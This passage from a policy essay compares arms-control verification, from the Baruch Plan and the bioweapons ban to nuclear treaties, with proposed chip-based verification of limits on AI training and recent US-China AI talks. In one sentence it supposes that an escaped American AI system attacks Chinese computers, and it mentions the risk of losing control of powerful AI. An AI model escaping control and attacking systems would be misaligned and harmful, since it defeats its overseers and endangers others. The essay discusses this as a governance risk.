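If a cheat who was caught lost a further 4 as a penalty, *d* would only have to be above a third, but no court or police force can impose a penalty on a great power. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that the prospect of being caught deters a state only if it expects a response. Usually the other side can respond only by starting to build too, which may come too late.

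### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American advisers that included Oppenheimer published the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspection alone could stop countries from building nuclear weapons. The same mines and factories can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at their owners' intentions. The report proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous mines and factories. Any uranium enrichment plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

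President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that the bombs be given up before the control system was in place.

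| Issue | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up international control, then dispose of the bombs | Ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Mines and factories | An international authority owns or manages the dangerous ones | Each country keeps its own |
| Inspection | Inspectors search for secret activity anywhere | None at first; in 1947, periodic visits to declared sites |
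| Punishment | The Security Council decides, without a veto | Countries punish their own citizens, and the veto remains |

Whether disarmament or inspection came first, one of the two countries would have been exposed. Only the United States had any bombs, about nine of them, so Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed it immediately with no way to check on the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union also expected America's allies to control the new authority.

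The veto was a less important obstacle than it seemed, because punishing a great power would probably mean war whatever the voting rules. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen the original report, thought Baruch's language on punishment added nothing and would almost certainly put the Soviet Union off.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was useless. The talks continued for more than a year without success, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

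Probably no version of the Baruch Plan would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had approached him earlier and more openly. American leaders were cautious too. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm, and the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini during the talks.

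Even governments that trusted each other more would have found an agreement hard to check. There were no satellites in 1946, and foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union. The Americans found out about the 1949 Soviet test only because one of their aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it over the Pacific.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

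The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as smallpox, plague and anthrax. Western governments had little idea of the scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected three years later, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If they did believe this, they were behaving like a state in the second table that expects its rival to cheat.

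In 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to sites suspected of biological weapons work. Visits to some civilian sites went ahead, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years.

Biological weapons are unusually hard to verify. A factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. There may also be no stockpile to count, because a country can keep a few frozen vials and grow the rest when it wants them. Suppose that a country has 1,000 laboratories and factories that could make a weapon, and that one of them does. If inspectors choose 30 at random each year and have a 50% chance of recognising the guilty one when they visit it, they have a yearly chance of success of

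30/1,000 × 0.5 = 1.5%.

Over ten years that comes to about 14%, far below the 50% that even the easier version of the game required. If a defector or an intercepted message narrowed the search to 30 sites, inspectors could visit them all in the first year and have a 50% chance of success.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in the country, which helped them expose its biological weapons programme. Iraq denied for four years that it had made such weapons, but the inspectors traced imports of about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, when the country's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Faced with that evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons. Iraq accepted these inspections only because it had lost a war, and no great power has accepted similar ones.

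Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in Geneva drafted a protocol to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries would have declared their most relevant sites, received visits at some of them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Several other countries also disliked parts of it, but the American decision ended the negotiations.

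The Americans were right that random visits would rarely catch anyone, but supporters of the protocol expected declarations and visits only to make cheating harder and to give investigators a starting point, as the import records did in Iraq. The secrecy that the Americans wanted to protect could also make defensive research hard to distinguish from a weapons program. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the aim was to understand the threat, which may well be true, but another country could have said the same about its own secret factory.

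The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system at the end of 2026. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification and other ways of strengthening it, but the group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might find suspicious patterns in trade records or satellite images, but inspectors would still have to visit suspicious sites to find out what was happening there.

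The convention banning chemical weapons, which took effect in 1997, is a more encouraging case. Its inspectors regularly visit factories that make ordinary chemical products, which shows that countries can accept inspections despite concerns about commercial secrets. By 2023 its members had destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones, because a militarily useful arsenal weighs many tonnes and can't be regrown from a vial. Inspection also did not stop Syria, whose forces used chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013.

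### Agreements that held for a time

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year to tell the two apart, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. Because they could not agree, the treaty left out underground tests. Inspections were not needed for tests in the air, which spread radioactive dust that other countries can detect from a distance.

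The partial ban greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race, since most of the nuclear tests in history took place underground after the treaty. France and China did not sign, and they kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had spy satellites. That year they signed an agreement to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers and a treaty to limit missile defences, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and took the radar down. The United States could safely wait that long because one radar would not have won a war.

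Later treaties went further. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 shorter-range and intermediate-range missiles in less than four years, while inspectors from each side monitored the gates of a missile factory in the other's country. Treaties on long-range weapons followed, starting in 1991. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Much of the fall was due to the end of the Cold War, and both governments might have scrapped many of the weapons without treaties. But without inspections, each would have had more reason to keep some in case the other did.

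The table compares the weapons and technologies that governments have tried to limit.

| What they tried to limit | What rivals can see without inspectors | Would a small hidden violation matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs in 1946 | Almost nothing | Yes, when nobody else had more than a few |
| Nuclear tests in the air | Radioactive dust, within days | Hardly |
| Long-range missiles from 1972 | Silos, submarines and bombers | Hardly, when each side had thousands of warheads |
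| Biological weapons | Almost nothing | Possibly |
| Training of powerful AI | Very large data centres | Unknown, and possibly decisive |

Even the successful treaties have not lasted. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it while covers hid their design. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 over American support for Ukraine.

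New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, without inspections, if the Americans did too. Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and he has often said that China should take part. China has so far refused to negotiate limits because its arsenal is much smaller. In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries met and issued a joint statement. It covered nuclear risk reduction, among other subjects, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), but that term can mean as little as better communication.

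### The AI race and the talks with China

Calls to slow AI development grew in 2026, with the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to take the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. The other two steps are harder because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind.

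The American government has refused to slow AI development. In September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). China's president, Xi Jinping, has called for international cooperation and offered to help developing countries build their own systems. That sounds more open to regulation, but helping those countries would also extend Chinese influence, and China has not offered to slow its own development.

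Trump later sounded less firm. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In the same period he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" to mean superintelligence. A president who believes that would need extremely reliable verification before agreeing to any limit.

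In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

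*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet again by November. The Chinese statement called the talks an AI dialogue and said "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether that meeting took place, as there was no clear public report of it by early December. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and three days before that date, Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled in a Caixin opinion article. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their summit covered many subjects.

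The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had set modest aims for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

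Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry said in its account that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands, according to the same article.

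TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major. A commander might comply by approving a whole campaign at the start and leaving each attack to a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

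A warning channel is easier to agree on because it limits nobody and needs no inspection. It could prevent a disaster if, for example, an escaped American system attacked Chinese computers and the American government needed to convince the Chinese government that the attack was not deliberate. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they agreed on the partial test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting some agreement, and the hotline did not itself cause the test ban.

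Unofficial talks have done some of the preparatory work. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants discussed how to rank AI risks and what "loss of control" means, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Shared definitions matter because governments can't enforce a limit if they define the danger differently.

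### Checking a limit on AI training

Most proposals for verifying a limit on AI start with computer chips. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training the most powerful systems takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, performs about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in practice. To carry out 10^27 calculations, roughly what a very large training run might need, in 100 days would take

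10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 290,000 chips.

With cooling, they would use around 400 megawatts, enough for a large city. A satellite could hardly miss the building and its power supply.

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described how inspection might work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model called Chinchilla. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Developers would keep a full account of their training, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the records on them matched. A register of chip sales would show whether any were missing. If a developer used 1% of its chips for secret training and each kept a trace, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them with a probability of

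1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%.

That would be good enough for an agreement even if cheating were worth 100 in the earlier game, as long as inspectors found the cheating in time.

The figure applies only to chips on the register. Many advanced chips already in use do not keep such records, and others go untracked. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China. American export controls, meant to slow China down, may also make a future register harder to keep. Chinese companies are turning to chips made at home, which American officials cannot count through Nvidia's sales.

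Better methods will also make cheating easier. If efficiency triples every year, after four years the same capability will need 81 times less computing. A developer could then do the training above with about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to check smaller sites, which would affect more businesses that pose no danger. A limit on training also would not cover improvements from letting an existing system think for longer or running many copies together.

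Inspectors might also learn how a company builds its models, or help someone steal one. Cryptography may reduce these risks. A developer could give inspectors a sealed digital fingerprint of its records, then repeat a small part of the training on a computer that both sides trust and show that the fingerprints match. New START inspectors relied on the same general idea when they counted warheads under covers.

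*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for employees who report violations. If one method failed, another might still detect cheating. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attack. Reports from employees need no new hardware, and a defector did more than any inspector to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Such reports would probably be less reliable in a country that punishes informers harshly.

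### The case against limits

Some people think that limits on weapons do more harm than good. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when countries need it most, because the hostility that makes them arm also prevents an agreement, while friendly countries that could easily agree have little need to. Critics can also point to the biological weapons ban, since the United States gave up its weapons while the Soviet Union secretly made more.

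The history partly supports Gray. The deepest cuts in nuclear weapons came as the Cold War was ending. But the two sides also agreed to limits in 1963 and 1972, when they were still bitter rivals, and both mostly kept them. Soviet cheating on the treaty banning biological weapons also did less harm than it might seem. The United States had given up its own programme because it thought it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it would probably have given the programme up even without the treaty.

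Bessent makes a similar argument about AI. According to AsiaOne, he said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The first table shows why a country that feels sure of its lead may refuse even a perfectly verified agreement. Suppose that the race will have a single winner, who gets 10 while the loser gets −10. A country that gives itself a 90% chance of winning expects

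0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8,

which is better than the 6 it would get from holding back. If its chance of winning falls below 80%, the agreement is better.

But this leaves out the danger that the winner loses control of what it has built. If there is a 5% chance that the race ends in a disaster worth −100 to everyone, the leader's expected result falls to

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × (−100) = 2.6,

and the agreement is much better even for a country that is almost sure to win. Whether a government should accept limits therefore depends less on how far ahead it is than on how likely it thinks such a disaster is. Bessent can be right that an American lead helps to protect against Chinese hackers without its being any protection against an American system that nobody can control.

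Narayanan and Kapoor object for a different reason. They expect knowledge of how to build powerful AI to spread whatever governments do, and they worry that restricting it to a few companies would leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards. They would rather prepare many institutions to withstand attacks. This is good advice for harms that people can survive and learn from, but it is less helpful if a single failure could do permanent damage.

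### The danger of too much control

An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide limit could itself become a threat. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this was largely guesswork. He was concerned mainly because a world government, unlike earlier tyrannies, would have no rivals. People in East Germany could see that life was better in the West, and their rulers had to worry about falling behind. Caplan also feared that people alarmed by other catastrophes might be persuaded to accept a world government.

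The objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. A register of advanced chips would affect a small number of companies, whereas stopping individuals from making weapons at home might require surveillance of everyone. But even a narrow system could grow. A device that lets inspectors see what a chip is doing might let a government switch off its opponents' computers, and Baker and his colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against this kind of abuse.

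The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report considered a similar danger, that a country might seize the international authority's factories on its territory and use them to build bombs. It proposed spreading the factories among several countries, so that if one government seized those within its reach, the others could do the same and no one would have a large advantage. Spreading AI data centres around the world in the same way might discourage a government from seizing them, but it would not protect against the theft of a trained model, which a thief could copy in minutes and run elsewhere.
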